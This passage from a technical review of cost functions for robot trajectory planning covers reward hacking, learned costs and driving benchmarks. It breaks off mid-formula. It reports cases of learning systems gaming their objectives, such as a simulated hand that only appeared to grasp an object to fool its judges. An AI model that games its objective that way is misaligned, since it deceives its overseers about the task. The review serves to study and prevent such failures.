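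The table describes some optimisers better than others. CHOMP changes one path in small steps, and neighbouring paths share most of their errors, so it has far fewer independent chances to find an error that makes a path look better than it is. Drnach and Zhao mention another weakness, which is that the best solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow. This applies to any optimiser with constraints. If TrajOpt's path runs exactly 5 cm from a shelf and the map is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the real clearance is below the required 5 cm half the time.

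Averaging several candidates can reduce the part of the error that varies independently between them. In a simple example from *Search or Scoring?*, candidates scatter around the correct solution and the real cost is the squared distance from it. With a shared offset of 1 cm and independent deviations of 3 cm, a candidate picked without regard to its deviation has an average cost of 1 + 9 = 10, while the mean of nine candidates has an average cost of 1 + 1 = 2. STOMP's weighted average may reduce some of this error too. But *SAFER* warns that the average can also score worse than the best candidate. For example, the average of a path to the left of a vase and one to the right can go straight through it.

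### Hackable costs

Better models would not remove cost errors. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a simplified objective, or proxy, could mislead an optimiser. They use rewards, where higher is better. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. For a trajectory planner, this means that the designed cost prefers one path and the intended cost prefers the other. Ties don't count, so a proxy may ignore a difference without being hackable.

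"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether it is safe to leave parts out therefore depends on their combined value.

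Skalse and colleagues prove that such safe omissions disappear when the robot can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. But for a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A robot that chooses among ten stored paths can therefore have a simplified cost for which switching to a lower-cost path never increases the true cost.

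The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to an arm with continuous joint angles. For such an arm, if the designed cost and the intended cost fall most steeply in different directions at some path, a small change to that path can lower the designed cost while raising the intended one. When the designed cost has no tilt term, this happens wherever tilting the cup a little further would shorten the path.

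Nearly every hand-written cost is hackable by this standard, so the label is of limited use. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that is closer to what an engineer wants to know. It calls a proxy hackable only if optimising it produces a policy that performs worse in reality than an existing one, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. For example, if a sampling planner's path has a real cost of 12 and the optimised path has a real cost of 11, the designed cost passes this test, even if a path with a real cost of 8 exists.

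Several documented cases involve robots, mostly simulated ones:

- **Half-Cheetah.** This simulated runner gets most of its reward for forward speed. According to Skalse and colleagues, one program learned to turn cartwheels and exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The failure therefore combined the reward with a weakness in the model.
- **Unfair opponents.** Dharna and colleagues describe a robotics experiment in which one program disturbed the joints of two learning robots. Its reward was the difference between their scores, which was meant to produce tasks of useful difficulty. It appeared to make the task easier for one robot and push the other much harder. The researchers did not fully establish how it told them apart.
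- **The claw.** A simulated hand moved between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward here came from people judging video clips, so this is not a failure of a hand-written formula. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

All three programs learned by trial and error. The closest parallel in trajectory optimisation is T-CHOMP, which could move an arm slowly through an obstacle and still report the path as collision-free.

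### What replanning can absorb

Robots can usually use feedback while following a plan. *Physical manipulation planning with differentiable closed-loop manipulation primitives*, a project description from Science of Intelligence, states that a trajectory carried out without feedback is likely to fail under real-world disturbances. With feedback, a controller can correct a lagging shoulder joint many times a second, and a planner can respond when someone moves the vase. In the sliding-block test, a controller that measured the block's position could have corrected much of the 1 m error.

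In a PhD thesis on robotics, Agboh observes that some physics-based plans succeed without feedback despite uncertainty, and presents a planner that switches between working with and without it. Another planner in the thesis pushes objects quickly when the task is easy and slowly when it needs accuracy.

Replanning works only if the robot detects an error while there is still time to correct it. If a planner needs 200 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.2 m/s moves 24 cm in that time, which is more than CHOMP's usual 20 cm margin. A robot hand moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² then needs another 10 cm to stop. A robot that has slipped and is already falling may have no good plan left. Drnach and Zhao accept that fast replanning helps with local disturbances, but argue that the planner itself should still allow for uncertainty.

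Replanning, even five times a second, can't account for an object that the sensors don't detect, such as a glass door, because the object is missing from every new map. Touch may reveal the door, but only after the robot has hit it. Replanning also doesn't correct errors in the cost function. If the function treats a person like a box, every new plan will too, however accurately the robot follows it.

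### Should a robot avoid all contact?

CHOMP, TrajOpt and STOMP all penalise contact with obstacles. In the introduction to *Robotic Manipulation*, a set of MIT course notes, Tedrake (2020) calls today's robots too afraid of collisions. Tedrake writes in the chapter *Motion Planning*, "I actually really dislike the problem formulation of collision-free motion planning." Tedrake doubts that people solve complex geometric problems each time they reach into clutter, and would rather see robots that work with rough plans and can still finish the job after an accidental bump.

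Some contact is also useful. Tedrake suggests that a robot loading a plate into a dishwasher should hold it loosely, touch one side of the slot on purpose and let the plate turn into place. This requires less accuracy than sliding the plate in without contact. A cost that penalises every contact rules out this easier method. *Collision-inclusive Manipulation Planning for Occluded Object Grasping via Compliant Robot Motions* (2024) applies the same idea to objects that the robot can't grasp at first. It uses contact with the surroundings to reduce uncertainty about positions, and includes tests on real robots with one and two arms.

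One argument for strictly avoiding contact is that, as Tedrake concedes in his course notes, things still go wrong when robots bump into the world. In a course demonstration where an arm clears clutter, the hand or the objects sometimes hit the cameras or bins, and Tedrake calls planning failures the system's biggest limitation. Predictions are also weakest during contact. Tedrake says that no leading manipulation system he knows of uses rigorous control theory to decide when the robot makes and breaks contact with objects. According to Robohub, one contact planner from his group relies on a simplified model that can't handle fast motions such as tossing an object.

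How hard a robot arm presses on something it bumps into depends heavily on the arm's stiffness. If the map is wrong by 1 cm, a stiff arm that behaves like a spring of 10,000 N/m presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load. A soft arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m presses with 2 newtons.

Tedrake's objection is convincing as an account of what people want from a robot, since hardly anyone minds if an arm brushes against a curtain. Many robots can't limit their force or recognise what they touch, and strict avoidance of contact makes up for this. A soft arm among plates can do without strict avoidance, and a designer could permit contact with listed objects up to a set force. Avoiding all contact is still the safer rule for a stiff arm that works next to a person and uses a map containing only distances.

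## Learning the cost from people and data

In their 2009 paper, CHOMP's developers proposed training the cost function on examples of good movements. They argued that it is hard to tell how changing a sampling planner's settings affects the robot's behaviour. CHOMP, however, minimises an explicit formula, so a learning program can trace a bad path back to the weights that gave it a low cost.

A learned cost is a cost function that a program fits to demonstrations, corrections, preferences or labels. People usually still choose the quantities the cost may depend on, and the program finds their weights. If a neural network replaces this weighted formula, it can also learn the quantities.

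### Inverse optimal control

A trajectory optimiser starts with a cost and looks for the best path. Inverse optimal control starts with a path and looks for a cost that would make it the best one. It assumes that the person who demonstrated the path came close to minimising some unknown cost, usually a weighted sum of known features such as length and closeness to obstacles. The program then repeats four steps:

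1. Add up each feature along the demonstrated path.
2. Plan a path between the same start and goal with the current weights, and add up its features.
3. Raise the weight of every feature that the planned path has more of than the demonstration, and lower the weight of every feature it has less of.
4. Plan again, and stop when the two sets of features match closely enough.

Suppose a person guides the arm around a vase. The path has a length of 6, in units of 10 cm, and 1 waypoint close to the vase. With both weights at 1, the planner prefers a path with a length of 4 and 2 waypoints close to the vase, because it costs 6 and the demonstration costs 7. The update is

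new weights = old weights + α × (planned features − demonstrated features)

With a step size α of 0.25, the weight on length becomes 1 + 0.25 × (4 − 6) = 0.5, and the weight on closeness becomes 1 + 0.25 × (2 − 1) = 1.25. The demonstration now has a cost of 4.25, and the planner's path has a cost of 4.5.

The maximum-margin form of the method demands a clearer win. The demonstration must beat every other path ξ by a margin L(ξ), which is larger for paths that differ more from it. The program minimises

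(λ/2)‖w‖² + w·f(demonstration) − min over ξ of [w·f(ξ) − L(ξ)]

where f lists a path's features and w lists their weights. The last two parts cancel out when the demonstration wins by the full margin. The first part keeps the weights small, because otherwise the program could reach any margin just by multiplying all of them. If the margin for the shorter path is 1, a lead of 0.25 is not enough. Ignoring the first part, a second update gives weights of 0 and 1.5 and a lead of 1.5. With no weight on length, the planner will accept very long detours, so the next comparison will raise that weight again.

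The maximum-entropy form allows for imprecise demonstrators. It gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−w·f(ξ)) and adjusts the weights to make the demonstration more probable. The update has the same form as before, but replaces the features of the single planned path with the average features of all paths, weighted by their probabilities. If the two paths above are the only ones, the demonstration starts with a probability of 27%, and the average features are 4.54 and 1.73. One update changes the weights to about 0.63 and 1.18, which raises the probability to 48%. For an arm with hundreds of waypoint angles, nobody can compute this average exactly, so programs estimate it from samples.

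Both forms depend on the search as well as the weights. If CHOMP settles on a path behind the vase when a better one exists in front of it, the program compares the demonstration with the wrong path and changes weights that may have been correct.

### Corrections and comparisons

A person can also correct a movement instead of demonstrating a whole one. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, the program can treat the new path as the demonstration and the original plan as the planner's path, then apply the same update. But a push often changes several features at once. If it also lifts the cup by 5 cm, the program may learn to carry cups higher.

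Comparisons take less physical effort. The robot shows two paths, A and B, and the person picks one. A common model of the answer is

P(A preferred) = exp(−C(A)) / [exp(−C(A)) + exp(−C(B))]

where C is the learned cost. If A costs 2 and B costs 3, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The program adjusts the cost to raise the predicted probability of the choices people actually made.

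*Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* (Zhou and Dragan, 2018) used this method to make an arm look happy, sad or hesitant while it carried, placed or handed over an object. They added a learned style cost to the usual sum of squared steps and minimised the total with TrajOpt. They created pairs for comparison by varying the optimised path with smooth shifts, built from the same kind of matrix inverse that CHOMP uses.

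They tried two kinds of style cost. The first used three features, chosen after watching motion-capture recordings of an actress: the hand's average distance from the base, its height and its angle from the vertical. For hesitation they added the speed of each step. The second was a small neural network that took the waypoints and the positions of the arm's parts as input. Even without its first layer, the network had more than 1,300 parameters, while the first kind of cost had three for the happy and sad styles. They trained each cost on only 15 or 16 answers.

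In one online study, 60 people rated the movements, and in another, 30 people ranked them by how well they matched each style. The cost learned with hand-made features and the one learned with a neural network both clearly beat plain smooth motion, and the ratings showed no conclusive difference between the two. When people had to pick one movement, they more often chose the one produced with hand-made features for happy and sad, and the one produced with the network for hesitant. These results are from 2018, when such networks were small, and people can judge emotional style from a video more easily than the risk of a collision.

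### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop may forget to keep the cup away from a person. The program will then learn, perhaps with high confidence, that distance to people doesn't matter.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use comparisons to fill such gaps. Their program first sorts the features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps its weight estimates for the well-learned features, discards those for the poorly learned ones and pulls those for the irrelevant ones towards zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. These paths will usually differ in a poorly learned feature.

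The robot can also tell the person which feature to look at. The model of the answer then becomes

P(A preferred) = exp(Σ βwφ(A)) / [exp(Σ βwφ(A)) + exp(Σ βwφ(B))]

where φ is the total of each feature, w is its weight in a reward and β is the attention the person pays to it. The minus signs disappear because the formula uses a reward instead of a cost. If the robot asks about distance to the person, the program sets β to zero for every other feature.

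This method was tested in simulations of a seven-jointed arm, starting from ten demonstrations. It achieved 13.0% more of the true reward than standard comparison learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations neglected two features.

Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who watched simulated movements of a robot arm with a coffee cup. The sorted starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them worked better still. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, but did not significantly prefer them overall. They had been told what the robot should do, so the study measured how well the method recovered a given goal, not the participants' own preferences.

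Explanations can make answers less informative about trade-offs between features. Suppose path A passes 30 cm further from the person than path B but 20 cm closer to the laptop. If the participant considers only the person and picks A, the answer doesn't show how much distance from the laptop is worth giving up, which the weights have to express. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined.

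The team also set up the method for a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The relevant features were the distances to the stove and the cat and how directly the blade pointed at the cat. The irrelevant ones were the distances to a mug, a piece of Lego and a Rubik's cube. The cost was learned offline from paths in a simulated copy of the kitchen.

Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding a robot by hand. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group in an earlier study rated corrective demonstrations at 31.7. The difference in total workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

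### Labels for whole trajectories

Sometimes a person can say only whether a whole movement was acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed, in bad weather or on a clear road. A designer could easily measure the time spent outside the lane, but no fixed limit on it would suit all these cases. The paper's experiments did not include this example.

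TraCeS learns which steps of a movement led to its rejection. A neural network processes the movement step by step and gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The product of these numbers is the predicted probability that the movement is still acceptable. For steps of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.98 and 1, it is 0.49. Each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its number, here 0, 0, 0.69, 0.02 and 0, so the third step accounts for most of the total. Hackett and colleagues used the same arithmetic for survival probabilities, but TraCeS learns the numbers from labels.

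Low and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies whose average total cost had to stay below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. They tested 12 simulated tasks, such as running as fast as possible under a speed limit. A hidden formula defined the violations, and the limit was 25 per run. In the main comparison, on eight tasks, their method, TraCeS, kept average violations below 25 in all eight, while a simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and the limit exceeded 25 in five. On the Half-Cheetah task, TraCeS earned about a fifth less reward than a standard method that was given the true cost.

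TraCeS used between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled runs per task, compared with 6,000 or 12,000 for the simpler method. That is still a lot for people to watch. Half-Cheetah runs lasted 1,000 steps with a label every 20 steps, so 2,749 runs could have up to about 137,000 labels. The simulator supplied the labels automatically. In a small test with a human labeller, who judged whether the Half-Cheetah fell within 150 steps, TraCeS did better than two rival methods with 100 labelled runs.

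Using this cost in a trajectory optimiser would take some adaptation. The cost of each step depends on the network's summary of everything before it, whereas STOMP assumes that the cost at a waypoint depends on that waypoint alone.

### A separate margin for each object

A distance field treats a laptop and a sponge alike. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, learn how far a robot should keep one object from another. They compute a safety score for each pair of objects and each distance d:

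score = (share of the time that people kept the objects within d) × (general safety of the pair)

The first factor comes from videos of a person moving objects safely around a table. If the cup is rarely within 20 cm of the laptop in the videos, this factor is small at 20 cm. The second comes from ChatGPT, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The full method also raises the second factor slightly as the distance grows.

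A trajectory optimiser can use the score to set a margin around each object. Chen and colleagues chose a minimum score of 0.1, so the margin extends to the distance where the score reaches 0.1. Without the adjustment for distance, the margin for a pair with a general safety of 0.2 is the distance within which the person kept the two objects half the time. For a pair with a general safety of 1, it is the shorter distance within which the person kept them a tenth of the time.

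In 16 robot experiments, 14 people ranked the resulting paths by how risky they looked. The table shows how often each method came first or in the top two, out of 224 rankings.

| Source of the path | First | First or second |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimiser with learned margins | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering the robot | 62 | 191 |
| Diffusion Policy, trained on demonstrations | 14 | 29 |
| GR00T, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 13 | 31 |

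The last two methods learned to produce movements directly from about 30 demonstrations. The result suggests that when demonstrations are scarce, learning a few margins for an ordinary optimiser may work better than learning the whole movement. But people judged only how risky the paths were, so an unnecessarily wide detour could still be judged best. The person's videos also covered only seven pairs of objects, and the distances in them may reflect habit or the shape of the table as well as caution.

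### Costs from language models

Language models now contribute to planning costs in several ways, including through ChatGPT's ratings. In CoRAL, a language model writes the cost terms and their weights directly. Merker and colleagues ask a language model how likely each feature is to be irrelevant to the task, and the likelier it is, the closer they pull the feature's weight to zero. If the model wrongly rates the cat as irrelevant, the program needs more answers to correct the error.

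*LLM-Assist* (2024) leaves ordinary driving to a planner with hand-written rules, which scores 15 possible movements. It calls a planner based on a language model only when the best score falls below a threshold. This saves computing time, but the language model cannot help when the rules wrongly give a movement a high score.

Chen and colleagues ask a model in advance and store the ratings and their reasons in a table, so people can read and correct them before the robot moves. They also showed ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 pictures of possible movements with a cup and asked for the least and the most risky. The answers varied between attempts. The faster version of ChatGPT agreed with human judges about the least risky shelf in four of five attempts, but about the least risky path in a kitchen in none of three. The learned risk field agreed with people on all four questions. However, the comparison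 covered only two scenes, and the risk field used 20 images of each movement while the language models were given two.

### Where learned costs fail

A program can't learn how much a feature matters if the feature never varies in its data or isn't on its list. If nobody was in the room during the demonstrations, any weight on distance to people fits the demonstrations equally well. Targeted questions help only if someone has thought to list the feature. If the list has no measure of the cup's tilt, the program can't distinguish two paths that differ only in tilt, whatever the person answers.

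Even with the right features, many cost functions can explain the same behaviour. In the vase example, the demonstration has a lower cost than the planner's path whenever the weight on closeness is more than twice the weight on length. Length and closeness weights of 0.5 and 1.25 satisfy this, and so do 0.1 and 5. If a third path with a length of 10 avoids the vase completely, the first pair of weights gives it a cost of 5, so the planner keeps the demonstrated path at 4.25. With the second pair, the third path costs 1 and the demonstrated path costs 5.6, so the planner takes the long detour.

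Labels also leave the cost partly undetermined. Low and colleagues note that if a program learns both a cost and a limit, adding the same amount to each leaves every prediction unchanged. They describe their step costs as useful substitutes for the hidden cost and do not expect to recover it exactly. In Zhou and Dragan's experiment, the hesitation cost with hand-made features made the arm start fast and slow down near the goal, while the network's cost made it start slowly and then speed up.

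The ambiguity does little harm as long as the robot meets situations like those in the data. In other situations, a learned cost may give a bad path a low score, and the optimiser searches for low scores. Zhou and Dragan's network overfitted to particular start and goal positions until they added rotated copies of the training paths. Low and colleagues keep collecting labels during training, because the policy's movements change as it learns. Later work has found programs that exploit rewards learned from images.

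Safe demonstrations make this problem harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues present it as a strength that their method needs no examples of knives near people or water on electronics, but Merker and colleagues warn that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour give too high a score to behaviour that people reject. Simulated bad examples, like the ones in their user study, can supply the missing examples without endangering anyone.

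### The case for written rules

People can read a hand-written cost and change one part of it. If an arm passes too close to a face, an engineer can find the margin for people and raise it from 30 cm to 50 cm. Learned weights on hand-made features keep much of this advantage. Zhou and Dragan could see that their happy style rewarded a high hand (a weight of −0.79) but almost ignored the arm's reach (0.03), although the actress had extended her arms to act happy. To change the network's style, they would have had to collect more answers or retrain it. Readable rules can still be hard to understand, like the STOMP weights whose effects users can discover only from the source code.

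The best-known evidence that written rules can also perform well comes from driving. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real traffic. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the planner's decisions determine where the car goes next. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine progress, comfort, keeping to speed limits and time to a possible collision. Most serious failures, such as causing a crash, reduce a scene's score to zero.

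The rule-based planner PDM-Closed follows the centre of a lane. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates the resulting 15 movements for four seconds and picks the one with the highest hand-written score. If that movement would still lead to a crash within two seconds, the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the car. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72. Even the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, scored 76 and 77.

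A planner can predict a human driver's path accurately and still drive badly. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network to predict that path. It scored 86 for prediction, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, but only 50 and 54 for driving, because its small errors added up until the car left the road.

This comparison had several weaknesses. PDM-Closed's hand-designed cost closely resembles the score used to judge the test. PDM-Closed also received the exact positions of all other vehicles. The reacting vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, on which PDM-Closed is based. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this may give planners based on that model an unfair advantage. Most importantly for trajectory optimisation, the learned planners mainly copied recorded paths, so the test did not compare a hand-written cost with a learned one.

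### How the driving comparison stands in 2026

The 20-point gap has nearly closed in ordinary traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collected recent results and added 16 textbook planners. In the table, the first score is for replayed traffic and the second is for reacting traffic. The Diffusion Planner learns from recorded driving, and CaRL learns by trial and error.

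| Planner | Method | Standard scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner | Rules | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | Learned, with rules | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 / 90.6 | not tested |

Look's planners use their own costs instead of a copy of the test's score, so their results suggest that the success of rule-based planners in 2023 did not depend entirely on copying the score. The hard scenes put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because researchers selected them from cases it handles badly.

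Planners that imitate recorded driving still lose points when other vehicles react. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reaches 82.59 in the standard scenes with reacting traffic, and the Intent2Drive system in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) scores 93.02 with replayed traffic but 84.05 with reacting traffic. However, part of rule-based planners' lead may come from the simple way the simulated traffic reacts. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with a more realistic simulation, the scores of rule-based and mixed planners fell.

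Of the purely learned planners in the table, CaRL comes closest to PDM-Closed in the standard scenes, and it combines learning with a hand-written objective. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, first examined an older reward that added up separate terms for speed, position and direction. It rewarded a car for standing still at a red light, so some policies learned to wait through green lights for the next red one. They replaced it with

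reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty

Each factor in CaRL's reward is 1 if the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. A crash ends the run. The total reward for progress is limited, so the car can't earn more by waiting. With four times as much data in each training update, the driving score in another simulator fell from 34 to 2 under the older reward but rose from 21 to 38 under CaRL's. In nuPlan's standard scenes, CaRL scored 1.5 points below PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic.

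Planners that use rules have kept a clearer lead over purely learned ones in unusual places. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed roadworks in 17 US cities from dashcam videos and tested planners there without retraining them. With replayed traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 53.0, three purely learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7, and a learned planner with rule-based safety checks scored 57.5. Rule-based planners have also continued to improve, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents one that significantly outperforms PDM-Closed.

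All these planners received exact positions, but Look also tested rule-based planners with the errors of a real vision system. It kept the vision part of UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a driving plan, and replaced only the planner. Nine of the 16 textbook planners drove better than UniAD's own, and the other seven drove worse. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, although a newer learned system reached 44.9 on the same scenes. The best textbook planner improved most around stationary and oncoming cars. It did not improve against cars that steered towards it, because the forecasts it relied on did not predict the turn.

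That planner closely resembles the arm planners. It finds a rough path around obstacles and then minimises a hand-written cost from several initial guesses. People chose the cost's terms, including comfort, speed and closeness to other vehicles, but Look set the weights by random search on 120 recorded training scenes. An engineer could tune an arm's cost in the same way and still read every term. But someone writing a cost for carrying a knife past a cat has much less to start from than someone writing one for driving, where there are marked lanes, speed limits and huge collections of recorded driving.

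## Testing a cost and checking its trajectories

An engineer who has written or trained a cost function for carrying a knife past a cat still has to test whether it produces good paths. The easiest tests to run need only the cost function and a few stored paths, so it makes sense to do them first. Searching for difficult situations takes a simulator and many planning runs. The check on a finished plan comes just before the robot moves.

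### Is the search or the cost at fault?

Suppose an arm carries a cup behind a vase, and everyone watching agrees that it should have gone in front. The fault could be in the cost function's weights or in the optimiser, and an engineer could spend weeks working on the wrong one. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, describes a quick way to tell which is at fault, called the Optimization Verification test. The engineer records the better path, for example by guiding the arm by hand, and computes its cost under the designed function.

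If the planned path costs 12 and the better, recorded path costs 9, the optimiser missed a path with a lower cost, so the search failed. If the recorded path costs 15 instead, the cost function is wrong, because it ranks the worse path first. A tie also counts against the cost function, because it doesn't distinguish the better path from the worse one.

The recorded path has to be better than the optimiser's, but it doesn't have to be the best possible one. In Ng's example, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, using a hand-chosen reward for smoothness and accuracy. If a human pilot lands better, the pilot's flight can serve as the comparison. For a robot arm, a second planner can also supply the better path.

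In his lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator before making this comparison. If the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is the problem. An engineer can then repeat the comparison for every bad result. In one of Ng's examples, the scoring function causes 95% of the errors and the search causes the rest, so even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them.

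The engineer should lightly smooth the recorded path before comparing its cost with the plan's, because the trembling of a person's hand raises the smoothness cost. The recording should have the same duration and number of waypoints as the plan, since a different number of waypoints changes the balance between the cost terms. With TrajOpt, the engineer should also use the same penalty coefficient for both paths.

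Even when the search is at fault, the cost may be wrong too. A better optimiser might find a third path, with a cost of 7, that tips the cup over. The test also can't begin until someone recognises a path as bad. If the motors wake a baby in the next room and nobody realises they were the cause, the search for a quieter path won't start.

### Pairs of paths with a known order

An engineer can also compare paths before anything goes wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) imagined one drive in which the car stays parked and another in which it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. Their tests are for rewards but apply equally to costs.

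Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the cost adds 1 for every 100 m left undriven and 20 for a collision.

| Drive | Cost of undriven route | Cost of collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Crashes halfway | 50 | 20 | 70 |

The crash has a lower cost than staying parked. Any collision penalty above 50 reverses that order, but a penalty just above 50 may still be far too low. Each kilometre driven lowers the cost by 10, so 6 km of driving offsets a penalty of 60. With that penalty, an optimiser that minimises expected cost chooses driving over parking as long as the car covers more than 6 km per collision. Raising that threshold to 100,000 km would require a penalty of 1,000,000.

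Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and could compare the crash with the parked car for nine reward functions. Seven ranked the crash higher. Even the strictest of the nine would have allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

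A high penalty can teach a program not to move at all, as happened to the simulated arm that stopped pressing its button. To avoid this in autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, or with a low collision weight that is raised to its true value as the driving improves. With STOMP, a very high penalty can also hide smaller differences in cost.

An engineer can make useful pairs for an arm by taking a path with a flaw and changing it as little as possible to remove the flaw. Suppose the arm tips the cup by 30 degrees as it passes the vase, and a copy of the path differs only in the wrist angles that keep the cup level. If the tipped path has a cost of 8.0 and the level one has a cost of 8.1, the cost function wrongly ranks the tipped path as better. The engineer can store such pairs and score them again after every change to the weights.

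Knox and colleagues list eight checks in all. The table turns each into a question about an arm's cost.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term prescribe a method, such as keeping the elbow high, instead of measuring a result? |
| Preference order | In each known pair, does the better path have the lower cost? |
| Risk tolerance | How many successful deliveries make up for one broken vase? |
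| Loopholes | Does one of the robot's bad habits lower its cost? |
| Missing attributes | Which consequences have no term? |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms charge for the same thing? |
| Trial and error | Did someone tune the weights until one optimiser behaved well? |
| Incomplete description | Could a colleague reproduce the problem, including its duration and time steps? |

A failure in the top four rows is a flaw in the cost, and a failure in the bottom four is a warning. Thirteen of the 19 publications had clear cases of shaping. For example, one reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The extra cost that made LittleDog lift its leg was also a shaping term.

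*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses these checks and reports no other comprehensive method for validating rewards. It describes checking by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour as impractical. Asking about missing attributes also reveals only those that people think of. An engineer who has never thought about noise will not list it, and will not write a pair of paths that differ only in noise.

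### Do the tests involve every weight?

Some weights in a cost function may not affect the result of any test in a set. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem in an industrial driving planner that scores many short candidate paths and follows the one with the lowest cost. The planner's cost function had six hand-set weights, for quantities such as sideways acceleration and speeding.

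One study multiplied one weight at a time by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 or 10, which gave 42 altered planners, and ran each through ten traffic scenes. If no change to a weight alters the car's path, the scenes probably don't test that weight. For example, if no candidate path breaks the speed limit, changing the speed-limit weight doesn't affect how the paths are ranked.

Every weight affected the path in at least one scene, but the weights for the speed limit and for sharp curves each did so in only one. Neither of these two changed the car's smallest distance to other objects or its highest acceleration. A scene in which the car drove straight ahead while another car passed in the opposite lane tested none of the weights. Laurent and colleagues counted any difference in the path as an effect, however small, which is a lenient test.

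An engineer can do the same with an arm. If multiplying the tilt weight by ten changes no path in the test set, the set needs a scene in which tilting the cup would save time. This method can reveal weights that the scenes don't test, but not terms missing from the cost function.

### Comparing wanted and unwanted outcomes before optimisation

A cost or reward can rank successes above failures and still make one kind of failure more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticHack* with learned visual rewards, neural networks that score a robot's movement from camera images and a written instruction. In their main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

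Training the arm's policy with Robometer, an existing visual reward, raised the success rate from 17% to 27%. However, the share of runs in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, from 14% to 25%. Training with the simulator's record of task completion as the reward raised success by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2.

The usual checks would have missed this. The success rate rose, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, close to chance. In most of the other failures, the robot barely moved a drawer, and these were easy to recognise.

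The average scores explain what happened. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. If training also penalises departures from the initial policy, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to

exp(reward / β)

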